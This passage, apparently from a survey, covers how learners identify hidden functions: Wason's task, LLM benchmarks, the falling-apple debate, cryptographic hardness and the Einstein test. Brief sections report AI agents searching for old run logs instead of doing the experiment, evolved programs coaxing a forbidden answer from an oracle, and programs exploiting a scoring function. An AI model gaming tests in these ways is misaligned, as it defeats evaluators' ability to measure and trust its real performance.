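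When nobody can check the learner's guess, the learner can test it on random strings, which Angluin showed gives a PAC guarantee. With ε and δ both 0.05, the learner accepts its first guess if it passes 74 random tests and its second if it passes 88, and each later guess must pass about 14 more than the one before. The final machine may still be wrong on rare strings, and random tests would almost never find the lock's combination. If the learner knows a limit on the number of states, it can replace the random tests with a finite set of tests that would expose any error, as a later section explains.

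### Wason's 2-4-6 task

People often choose their queries badly, as the psychologist Peter Wason reported in 1960. He told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each one he said whether it fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but many participants first thought of a narrower one, such as "even numbers that go up by two". They then proposed triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules.

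*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Wason's results. Of 29 participants, 6 were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 were eventually right. Those who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Psychologists call this behaviour confirmation bias and long regarded it as irrational. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that whether it is irrational depends on how the guess relates to the rule. The table follows the account of their analysis in *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026).

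| The guess | A test that fits the guess refutes it | A test that does not fit the guess refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| is narrower than the rule | never | if the answer is yes |
| is broader than the rule | if the answer is no | never |
| partly overlaps the rule | if the answer is no | if the answer is yes |
| has nothing in common with the rule | always | if the answer is yes |

Wason's participants were in the situation in the first row, where the guess is narrower than the rule. Everything that fits the guess then also fits the rule, so only a triple that the participant expects to fail can show that the guess is wrong, and it does so only if it fits the rule. For example, the answer to 1, 2, 3 is yes, which refutes "even numbers that go up by two", but the answer to 6, 4, 2 is no, which is consistent with that guess.

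When both the rule and the guess cover few inputs, the participants' strategy of testing inputs that fit their guess can be far more informative than testing other inputs. Suppose that 10 inputs out of 1,000 fit the rule, 10 fit the guess, and 5 fit both. A random test from the 10 inputs that fit the guess has a 50 percent chance of refuting it. A random test from the other 990 inputs has a chance of 5 in 990, or about half a percent.

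The splitting rule explains both cases. A query is useful if the functions the learner still considers possible disagree about its output. Someone who considers only one rule cannot tell that 8, 10, 12 is a poor test, because they have not thought of another rule that gives the same answer.

### Language models as questioners

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested twelve language models on a word-based version of Wason's task, since the models had probably read about the original. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". On each of up to twenty turns, the model either states its current guess and proposes three more items, or announces its answer. A separate copy of the same model, which is given the rule, judges whether the items fit.

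OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat did best on a selection of 100 games, finding the rule in 75 percent. GPT-OSS-120B found it in 68 percent and GLM-5 in 58 percent. All three are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best of the others, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41 percent. Small reasoning models did worst, with 21 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 12 percent for GPT-5-Nano. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so 75 percent is not a reliable estimate of how well the best current systems do.

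Models that mostly proposed items fitting their own guesses found fewer rules. The rank correlation between the share of these confirming tests and the success rate was −0.78. Only 27 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fitted its guess, compared with 66 to 82 percent for the models without reasoning. A statistical model that Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted to all 1,200 games implies that raising the share of confirming tests from 25 to 75 percent cuts the odds of success to about an eighth.

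The design of the games explains much of this. The examples come from a narrow category, so most guesses are narrower than the rule, and confirming tests reveal nothing when a guess is too narrow. The correlation would probably be weaker, or even reversed, in games where the first guess was usually too broad. Mistakes by the judging copy of the model made no clear difference, although the researchers checked only one proposed triple and one announced answer per game.

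In 92 percent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter *a*". These guesses may have led it away from the category, but they could also be a result of failing, since a longer game gives a model more time to try strange ideas.

A correlation between models cannot show that better questions would raise a given model's success rate. Jhaveri and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the instructions. In 80 games, they gave each model one triple of numbers and up to 45 turns to find a hidden rule. Under the "Think-in-Opposites" instructions, the model had to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Under the "Dual-Goal" instructions, it had to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not.

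The average success rate of six models in reasoning mode rose from 42% to 55% with the first set of instructions and to 57% with the second. The average for five models without reasoning rose from 19% to 25% with the first set but fell to 13% with the second. The success rate of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 73% to 78% with either set. All these models date from 2024 or 2025 and now have successors.

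The same experiment also provides evidence that confirming tests are not the only cause of failure. Jhaveri and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the largest model's success rate from 33 to 41 percent, even though its tests became much more confirming, with the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests falling from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller models changed in the same way. Evidently, a model can gain more from thinking of better rules than it loses by testing them badly.

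### Circuits, ciphers and other black boxes

Wason's task allows only yes-or-no answers about one kind of rule. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 96 hidden functions of six kinds: computer algorithms, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and game strategies. In most tasks, the model makes 10 or 20 queries and then must predict the outputs for inputs it has not tried.

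The 19 models, all from 2024 or 2025, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six tasks with ten queries, scoring over 70 percent on most of the easy functions and about 40 percent on most of the hard ones. The companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date, but the way the models chose their queries is still instructive.

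Yin and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini used the outputs they had seen to choose later inputs. In one condition, the model saw each output before choosing its next input. In the other, it had to choose all ten inputs before seeing any outputs. On circuits and ciphers, each model did about as well in one condition as in the other.

One of the circuits had eight input bits and combined them with *exclusive or*, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Even with immediate feedback, o4-mini used nine of its ten queries on inputs with at most one 1. Ordinary *or* gives the same output as exclusive or unless both bits are 1, so o4-mini could not tell the two apart from those nine queries. It then got every test question wrong. On a cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro used its first queries on single letters, which cannot show how a cipher rearranges a message. By contrast,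 one message containing the whole alphabet would be enough to solve any cipher that always replaces a given letter with the same symbol.

Ten queries may be too few for any model to identify some of the functions. Yin and colleagues estimate that about 10¹² circuits are possible with four inputs and eight gates. The output shows the values of all eight gates, so each answer carries at most 8 bits, and even a perfect learner may need five queries. For hard circuits with ten inputs, they estimate that 8 to 14 queries are necessary. Their upper limits are less reliable because they rely on the claim that the number of queries needed never exceeds the teaching dimension. The threshold functions above are a counterexample, with a teaching dimension of 2 and a worst case of twenty queries.

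Doubling the number of queries raised average accuracy by more than ten percentage points in three tasks and hardly at all in the other three. The models also got a second attempt at each test question, so the gains may not come from the extra queries.

### Probing a hidden player

A learner often cannot choose the input directly. For example, a biologist can change an animal's surroundings but cannot put its brain into a chosen state. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this difficulty with 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker. The learner watches a hidden program play and can also write opponents, called *probes*, to draw the program into revealing situations. The learner then has to write a program that makes the same moves.

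The score compares the moves of the learner's program with those of the hidden program in new games. A simple starting program is used to measure the initial difference, and the score is the share of that difference that the learner removes. Each of the twelve models had five rounds, and in each round it could watch twenty games and make up to five probes. The models included GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Google's Gemma 4. Many of them, including GPT-5.5, now have successors.

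When every model had the same basic software tools, GPT-5 did best, removing 72 percent of the difference, and GPT-oss-120b did worst, removing 34 percent. These figures use each model's best round, so they don't reflect later revisions that made the program worse. Such revisions occurred on 16 to 55 percent of the targets, depending on the model.

Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models both with and without probes. The table gives the average remaining difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking programs from the pool without learning anything would give 0.35.

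| Model | With probes | Watching only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much from the probes. Part of its gain may come from having more games to study, since the probes gave it games beyond the twenty it watched. GPT-5 wrote careful probes, such as an opponent that avoided collisions so that the game would last longer and show more situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

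The scoring may also understate the value of good probes. Opponents in the test games come from the same pool as those in the games the learner watches, so the score depends mostly on situations the learner would have seen anyway. A probe that reveals how the hidden program behaves in a rare situation adds little to the score, even if it rules out many wrong programs.

The software tools and reasoning effort also affected the results. GPT-5.5's average difference was 0.15 with the basic tools and low effort. It fell to 0.12 with OpenAI's own coding tool, and to 0.08 with higher effort as well.

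### Worlds with invented laws

In all these tests, the hidden function might resemble something in a model's training data. ARIA, a British research funding agency, tried to prevent this by inventing worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five rules. The model has three to six instruments and up to 24 hours. It repeatedly proposes several hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment and records the result.

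| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

ARIA tested only Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores rose sharply over the six months before June 2026, and both models in the table now have successors.

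ARIA scored the models generously in two ways. First, it ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model that finds all the rules in 30 percent of its runs would do so at least once in three tries 66 percent of the time. Second, ARIA did not penalize wrong rules, so a model could list every rule it thought possible. The scores show that some models can find strange rules by experiment, but they don't show that the models can tell which of their rules are right.

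In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. ARIA calls this rational, since old logs are useful evidence. But it spoiled the test, so the agency then isolated each run.

### Paying for answers

In another experiment, programs had to identify hidden functions of one real number, and asking the wrong kind of question became the winning strategy. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this game, which was played by programs from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the versions that score highest. Each correct function earned 1,000 units. A program could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at any point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an *oracle*, a language model that knew the function. It could also spend 10 units to ask a different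 language model for help, such as writing code. The game ended after five wrong answers.

The oracle could answer questions that no finite number of values can settle, such as whether the function is periodic. At first the search produced programs that queried the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, requested its value at some points, and passed all the results to the other model, which wrote a program to search for the exact formula.

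Scoring each program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers had to use a very cheap model as the oracle. They had told it never to reveal the function, but some phrasings made it state the function at the start of its reply, as in "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". The search favoured programs that got such a reply as quickly as possible, because the score did not distinguish them from programs that worked out the function.

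The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". Each answer could now carry at most one bit of information, but the cheap model often got hard questions wrong. Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent, and a model may make the same error about a function every time. The final programs beat those that could only request values, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

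The scoring function, like the oracle, can be a weak point in such a system. AlphaEvolve cannot modify this function, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that its programs sometimes raise their score by returning an unexpected type of data that the function mishandles.

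## How much a very capable learner can infer from little data

Many of the language models in the previous section asked poor questions or overlooked what the answers implied. A more capable learner would waste less of its data, and some writers on artificial intelligence think it could learn an enormous amount from very little. Their best-known example is a learner that works out Einstein's theory of gravity from a few pictures of an apple.

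### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a story to argue that a very capable learner can infer a lot from little data. In the story, people as clever as Einstein are common on Earth, and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. They stop after about a month and a half, having sent 4,194,304 bits that form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automata.

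To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists in the story show gifted students only the first 32 rows, then test the students' theories on the other 224. They regard complicated theories fitted to the whole grid as probably worthless.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented this theory by the third frame. It would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but one the superintelligence was actively considering. He accepts that there is a limit to what data can settle, since one more bit can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Even so, if a law takes 1,000 bits to state, a simplicity prior gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so roughly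 1,000 bits of evidence could make it likely, and the grid in the story contains about 4,000 times as many bits.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal objects in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of those bits may have nothing to do with the law. For example, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records many pixels but almost no information.

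A learner can infer very little about motion from three video frames of a falling apple. If the frames are 1/30 of a second apart, the apple falls 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, which gives its acceleration. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the learner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

Even after many frames, the learner knows only that apples accelerate downwards. titotal lists several explanations that involve no attraction between masses. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might have some unseen property like electric charge. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which seems to count against Newton's law. But if they weigh 0.1 kilograms each and are half a metre apart, the force between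 them is only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. It would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the learner has to suppose that an object outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it.

Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's would be harder still. For an apple near the ground, their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. If each frame locates the apple to within a millimetre and the errors are independent, averaging them down to a nanometre takes about 10¹² frames, or a thousand years of video. Even then, a slightly different value for the strength of gravity would account for the difference.

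Astronomers distinguished general relativity from Newton's theory of gravity by measuring effects for which the two theories predict different values. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that general relativity gives this number without any adjustment. General relativity also predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919.

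### Considering a theory and confirming it

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a photograph records much more than motion. Shadows show where the light source is, and drops of water on the apple bend the light passing through them. A learner might work out the laws of light from such clues, and those laws led Einstein to relativity. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, one for each colour filter, so it loses nearly all of the spectrum.

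Another reply is that general relativity may not be the more complicated theory. Its central equation is short for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and the length of a law is different from the length of a program that simulates its effects. Which theory is simpler therefore depends, again, on the choice of language. General relativity looks natural to someone who knows, as Einstein did in 1915, that the speed of light is the same for every observer, but a learner with only three frames of an apple doesn't know this.

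The law is also only a small part of what the learner has to infer. To predict the pixels, a hypothesis must describe the apple, the planet, the camera and how the camera encodes its pictures, which may take far more bits than the law. Newton's and Einstein's theories both need this description, so it makes little difference to the choice between them. But it puts both at a disadvantage against a rule like "red patches accelerate down the picture", which can be stated without describing a planet.

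titotal illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer-generated. Neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's, so a learner that inferred either one would have been wrong about the world in the pictures. One can answer that somebody made the pictures, and that the existence of people with computers is evidence about the world outside. That is true, but it makes the inference even longer.

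Much of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a hypothesis. Under a simplicity prior, general relativity has some weight before the first frame arrives. If Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the frames equally well, the ratio of their weights stays the same. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, and the calculations above make that very hard to defend. Yudkowsky's words could also mean only that the theory would be on the learner's list of hypotheses. A learner with unlimited computing power would list it, but it would also list countless other theories that fit the frames just as well.

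### Enough information but not enough computation

Unlike Yudkowsky's ideal learner, real learners can't examine every hypothesis, and in some problems this is the only obstacle to identifying the function. A *block cipher* is a function that uses a secret key to turn a block of text, the *plaintext*, into an unreadable block, the *ciphertext*. AES, the most widely used cipher, works on 128-bit blocks and can use a 128-bit key. The algorithm is public, so only the key is unknown. With a 128-bit key, the hypothesis class contains 2¹²⁸ functions, each with a short description.

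Suppose a learner knows one block of plaintext and its ciphertext. If a wrong key behaves like a random function, it produces this ciphertext with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸. There are about 2¹²⁸ wrong keys, so on average one of them fits. With a second known block, the expected number of wrong keys that fit is

2¹²⁸ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸,

or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Two blocks hold only 32 characters of text, yet they almost certainly determine the key.

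Finding that key by trying keys one at a time takes about 2¹²⁷ trials on average, or 1.7 × 10³⁸. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys per second would need 5.4 trillion years, about 390 times the age of the universe. The best published attacks on AES are faster than this search by only a small factor. A large quantum computer could reduce the search to about 2⁶⁴ steps, but it would have to perform most of them in sequence.

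More examples don't help. Suppose the learner only has to predict the first bit of each ciphertext. 1,835 random examples are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the PAC formula for finite classes. A majority vote of all the keys that fit the data so far would make at most 128 mistakes, by the argument given earlier for votes weighted by simplicity. Both methods need a way to search 2¹²⁸ keys. Nobody knows a practical method that does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

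### Functions that no fast learner can predict

AES has resisted attack for decades, but nobody has proved that it is secure. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build functions that are provably unpredictable if pseudorandom generators exist. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches *n* random bits into 2*n* bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. "Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some power of *n*.

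The generator can be used to build a *pseudorandom function* whose secret key is an *n*-bit string. *G*₀ and *G*₁ denote the left and right halves of the generator's output. To compute the function on the input 011, one applies *G*₀ to the key, then *G*₁ to the result, then *G*₁ again. Each input bit determines which half is used, so each input corresponds to a path through a binary tree. An *n*-bit input leads to one of 2ⁿ endpoints, but computing its output takes only *n* steps.

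The proof that the function is unpredictable starts by supposing that a fast program could distinguish it, after querying *q* inputs, from a function whose outputs are all coin tosses. The proof then replaces the generator's output with real coin tosses at one branching point after another. The *q* queries pass through at most *qn* branching points, so at least one replacement must account for 1/(*qn*) or more of the difference that the program detects. At that point the program is distinguishing the generator's output from coin tosses, which contradicts the assumption about the generator.

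A learner that predicted unseen outputs noticeably better than chance could also distinguish the function from coin tosses. So no fast learner can predict them that well, even if it chooses its own queries and can give its answer as any program. Yet because the class has only 2ⁿ functions, about 14*n* + 60 random examples contain enough information to learn any of them with ε and δ both at 0.05.

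The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby later showed that they do if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no fast program can reverse on more than a tiny share of inputs. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. A proof would also resolve a major open problem in mathematics by showing that P differs from NP.

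In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that the difficulty also applies to classes of functions that people do try to learn. They used public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The RSA system encrypts a number *x* by raising it to a public power and keeping the remainder after division by a public number. With a power of 3 and a divisor of 33, the numbers 2, 5 and 7 become 8, 26 and 13. If the target function takes an encrypted number and returns the last bit of the original, the examples are 8 → 0, 26 → 1 and 13 → 1.

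Anyone can make any number of these examples without the secret key. If a fast learner could learn the target from them, an eavesdropper could generate a sample, run the learner and read other people's messages. No known method on ordinary computers can read those messages without the key when the divisor has 600 digits.

Kearns and Valiant showed that with suitably prepared inputs, small logical formulas, finite automata and shallow neural networks can all compute decryption functions of this kind. Unless someone can break RSA or solve one of a few related problems, no fast learner can beat chance on every function in these classes from random examples. Angluin's L* algorithm learns finite automata quickly, but it chooses which strings to ask about and receives counterexamples to its wrong guesses. Even a learner that chooses its inputs cannot learn pseudorandom functions quickly.

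These results show that each class contains some functions that are hard to learn, and the proofs use functions designed to hide a secret. A learner can still do well on the other functions in the class. For example, Kearns and Valiant's theorem covers neural networks, but people routinely train them successfully.

Physical laws also differ from ciphers in that a nearly correct law makes nearly correct predictions, so a physicist can start with a rough law and improve it. Newton's theory is false, but its prediction for the turning of Mercury's orbit is off by only 43 arcseconds per century. A codebreaker can't work this way, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces ciphertext that looks unrelated to the correct ciphertext, with no sign that the key is close. The hardness of ciphers is therefore little evidence about the hardness of physics, though some laws of nature may still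 be hard to find.

### Levin's universal search

A learner that doesn't know where to look can still search systematically. Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, runs all programs side by side and gives a program of *L* bits about 2^(−*L*) of the running time. It stops when a program passes a test, such as reproducing the whole sample. If some program of *L* bits passes after *t* steps, the search succeeds within about 2^*L* × *t* steps. This guarantee relies on no unproven assumption, but the computer must be able to carry out the test.

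Universal search is practical for short programs. If the program's length *L* is 40 bits and its running time *t* is a million steps, the search takes about 10¹⁸ steps, which a very fast supercomputer can do in seconds. But each extra bit of program length doubles the time. A program that contains a 128-bit key is longer than 128 bits, so universal search is no better than trying the keys one by one.

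Explaining a photograph takes even longer programs. At a minimum, the learner needs a program that draws solid objects as they look from a given position. Very compact programs of this kind are about 64 bytes, or 512 bits, long. If each of the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe tested one program every nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they would test only the programs up to about 357 bits long.

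People worked out how solid objects appear in pictures without any such search, because they could find the parts separately. A learner might first notice that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, then arrange them in a grid, then try treating the grid as a view of three-dimensional objects. Each step makes the data easier to predict, so the learner can tell it is on the right track. How much a real superintelligence could infer from a video therefore depends on whether such intermediate steps lead to the right theory, which can't be determined by counting the bits in the video and the theory.

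### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities of humans. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports his view that current systems solve problems within existing knowledge but don't produce new scientific hypotheses comparable to general relativity.

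According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test instead sets the bar for superintelligence, because Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. This is a fair objection to using the test as a definition, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 would have passed it. But the test is still just as useful as evidence about what a learner can infer from a given body of knowledge.

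Einstein's 1907 review article proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so text up to 1911 would include the physical insight on which he built general relativity. The system would still have to work out the rest, but a 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder.

In a stricter version of the test, a committee would choose the breakthrough without telling the system's builders, so that they could not prepare for it. The training text would have to exclude everything written after the breakthrough. The system could ask for experiments, and a team of experts would give it the results of any that were possible at the time. It would pass if its theory were formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The hardest part is wording the question, because an examiner who knows the answer can easily give it away by mentioning the observations that later proved important.

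### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have begun to train models only on text from before a chosen year. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis produced GPT-1900, a language model trained on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one stage of the training, reports a score of 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation and lists a later version as the best.

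That score is weak evidence that the model can discover physics. The model was given the puzzling observations and asked why the old theory fails, whereas physicists in 1900 had to decide which of many oddities to pursue. It had also practised this kind of reasoning during reinforcement learning, so it had help from someone who knew the later physics. *GPT-1905* describes a sister model with 3.29 billion weights, trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. That text covers Max Planck's early work but not special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time without gravity.

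The largest of these models is Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They quote Hassabis's question about general relativity but don't report testing it. Talkie-1930 could not provide a fair test, because its training text runs to fifteen years after Einstein's paper, and newspapers reported widely on the 1919 eclipse. Researchers could instead test whether it can rediscover something later, such as Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation.

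Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text, with no knowledge of digital computers, could learn to program from examples in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem in a standard set of Python exercises. The models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they slowly improved with size. All their correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse a function, but devising a new theory of gravity would be far harder.

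Keeping later knowledge out was also hard. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because misdated modern documents and later editors' notes can get past the filters. Claude models also judged Talkie's answers and took part in practice conversations during training, which gave it some modern habits.

Even with a perfect filter, the text would be scarce and often badly scanned. In one experiment, training on old books transcribed by conventional software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. If such a model failed the Einstein test, the cause might be too little text,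 and the failure would be weak evidence about the much stronger systems of 2026. Those systems can't take the test because they were all trained on text about general relativity.

### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot make the leap

Without a decisive test, the debate has relied on arguments about how Einstein made his discovery. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could not have made it. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction is deriving consequences from a rule, induction is deriving a rule from many cases, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction but lack the means for abduction.

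His main evidence is that Newton's theory left Einstein almost no prediction errors to correct, so a system that learns by reducing such errors would have had little to learn from. Physicists knew of one anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, and had attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. They had also verified to one part in a billion that an object's *inertial mass*, which resists acceleration, equals its *gravitational mass*, which determines the pull of gravity on it. Newton's theory could accommodate this equality by assuming it.

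Zahavy considers the objection that Einstein was looking for a shorter overall description, one that united inertia and gravity. He replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect, and that a system optimized for compression might instead add a planet. Einstein had to work through long, ugly equations to reach the theory. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, a mistake that took two years to correct.

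The 1913 mistake shows how one faulty test can remove the right hypothesis from a search, but it doesn't show that the available information favoured Newton. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions and find mistakes like the one of 1913. He also thinks that a model could notice where theories contradict each other. For example, gravity acts instantly at any distance in Newton's theory, while special relativity rules out influences faster than light. A learner that treats such contradictions as errors would have had something to correct even without a failed prediction.

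The learner still has to get from the contradiction to the right new assumption. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist releases all appear to fall at the same rate, as they would on a planet. titotal uses the same ambiguity as an objection to Yudkowsky, since the falling apple might be in an accelerating spaceship. Einstein turned the ambiguity into a principle by requiring the laws of physics to be the same in the accelerating box as on the planet.

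Zahavy believes that Einstein needed physical sensations to take this step, and that a language model can't take it because it only handles words. He therefore proposes using *world models* such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which are programs that simulate an environment a system can act in. A system could then cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) similarly proposes that a language model call on a simulator at a few points in its reasoning.

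The claim that language models are incapable of this step goes beyond the evidence. Einstein said that words played little part in his thinking, but that doesn't show that everyone must reach the idea the same way. Zahavy reports no experiment in which a model with a simulator succeeds and one without it fails. A simulator might not help, either. One programmed with Newton's gravity will reproduce Newton's predictions, and one that learns from ordinary videos will be limited by the same lack of precision as titotal's webcam.

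Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that something is missing but give a different reason. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. AI systems have contributed to the first two kinds, but they put a question mark beside the third, which includes general relativity. Early programs searched for explicit formulas, they note, while the most celebrated recent ones, such as Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, predict accurately without giving a theory. They attribute this mostly to what people have chosen to build and reward. If they are right, researchers could close the gap by changing their goals, even without simulated lifts.

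Other researchers avoid historical text. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) cites Hassabis's proposal but uses invented physical worlds, as ARIA did, and tests separate steps of the reasoning, such as turning a regularity into a rule that someone else can apply. Researchers can test the strongest current models this way because no book contains the answers. However, an invented world is usually far simpler than the physics of 1911, and its designers already know that a compact law exists.

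Researchers can also give a current system everything physicists know today and ask for a theory nobody has. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the work used about 400 million tokens and drew mixed reactions, and that the mathematician and physics critic Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". A person directed the work, so it doesn't show what the system could have found alone.

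Judging such a proposal also takes more than checking its mathematics. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), which takes up Zahavy's argument, points out that a formal check confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, including string theory, but no experimental result favours one of them. A learner can list them all, as it can list Newton's and Einstein's theories from the video of the apple, but it needs a different measurement to choose between them.

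## Testing from outside whether a system has the right function

An examiner often knows which function a system should compute and wants to find out whether it does. The system is a *black box* for her if she can see its outputs but not its workings, as when a bank tries out software from a supplier or a teacher questions a pupil. She can work out the right answer for every input she tries, so she learns from each test whether the box is right on that input. But she doesn't know which function the box computes, so the limits on inferring a function from examples apply to her too. If she can't rule out any function in advance, a box that has passed every test could still be wrong on every input she hasn't tried.

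### When a set of tests is adequate

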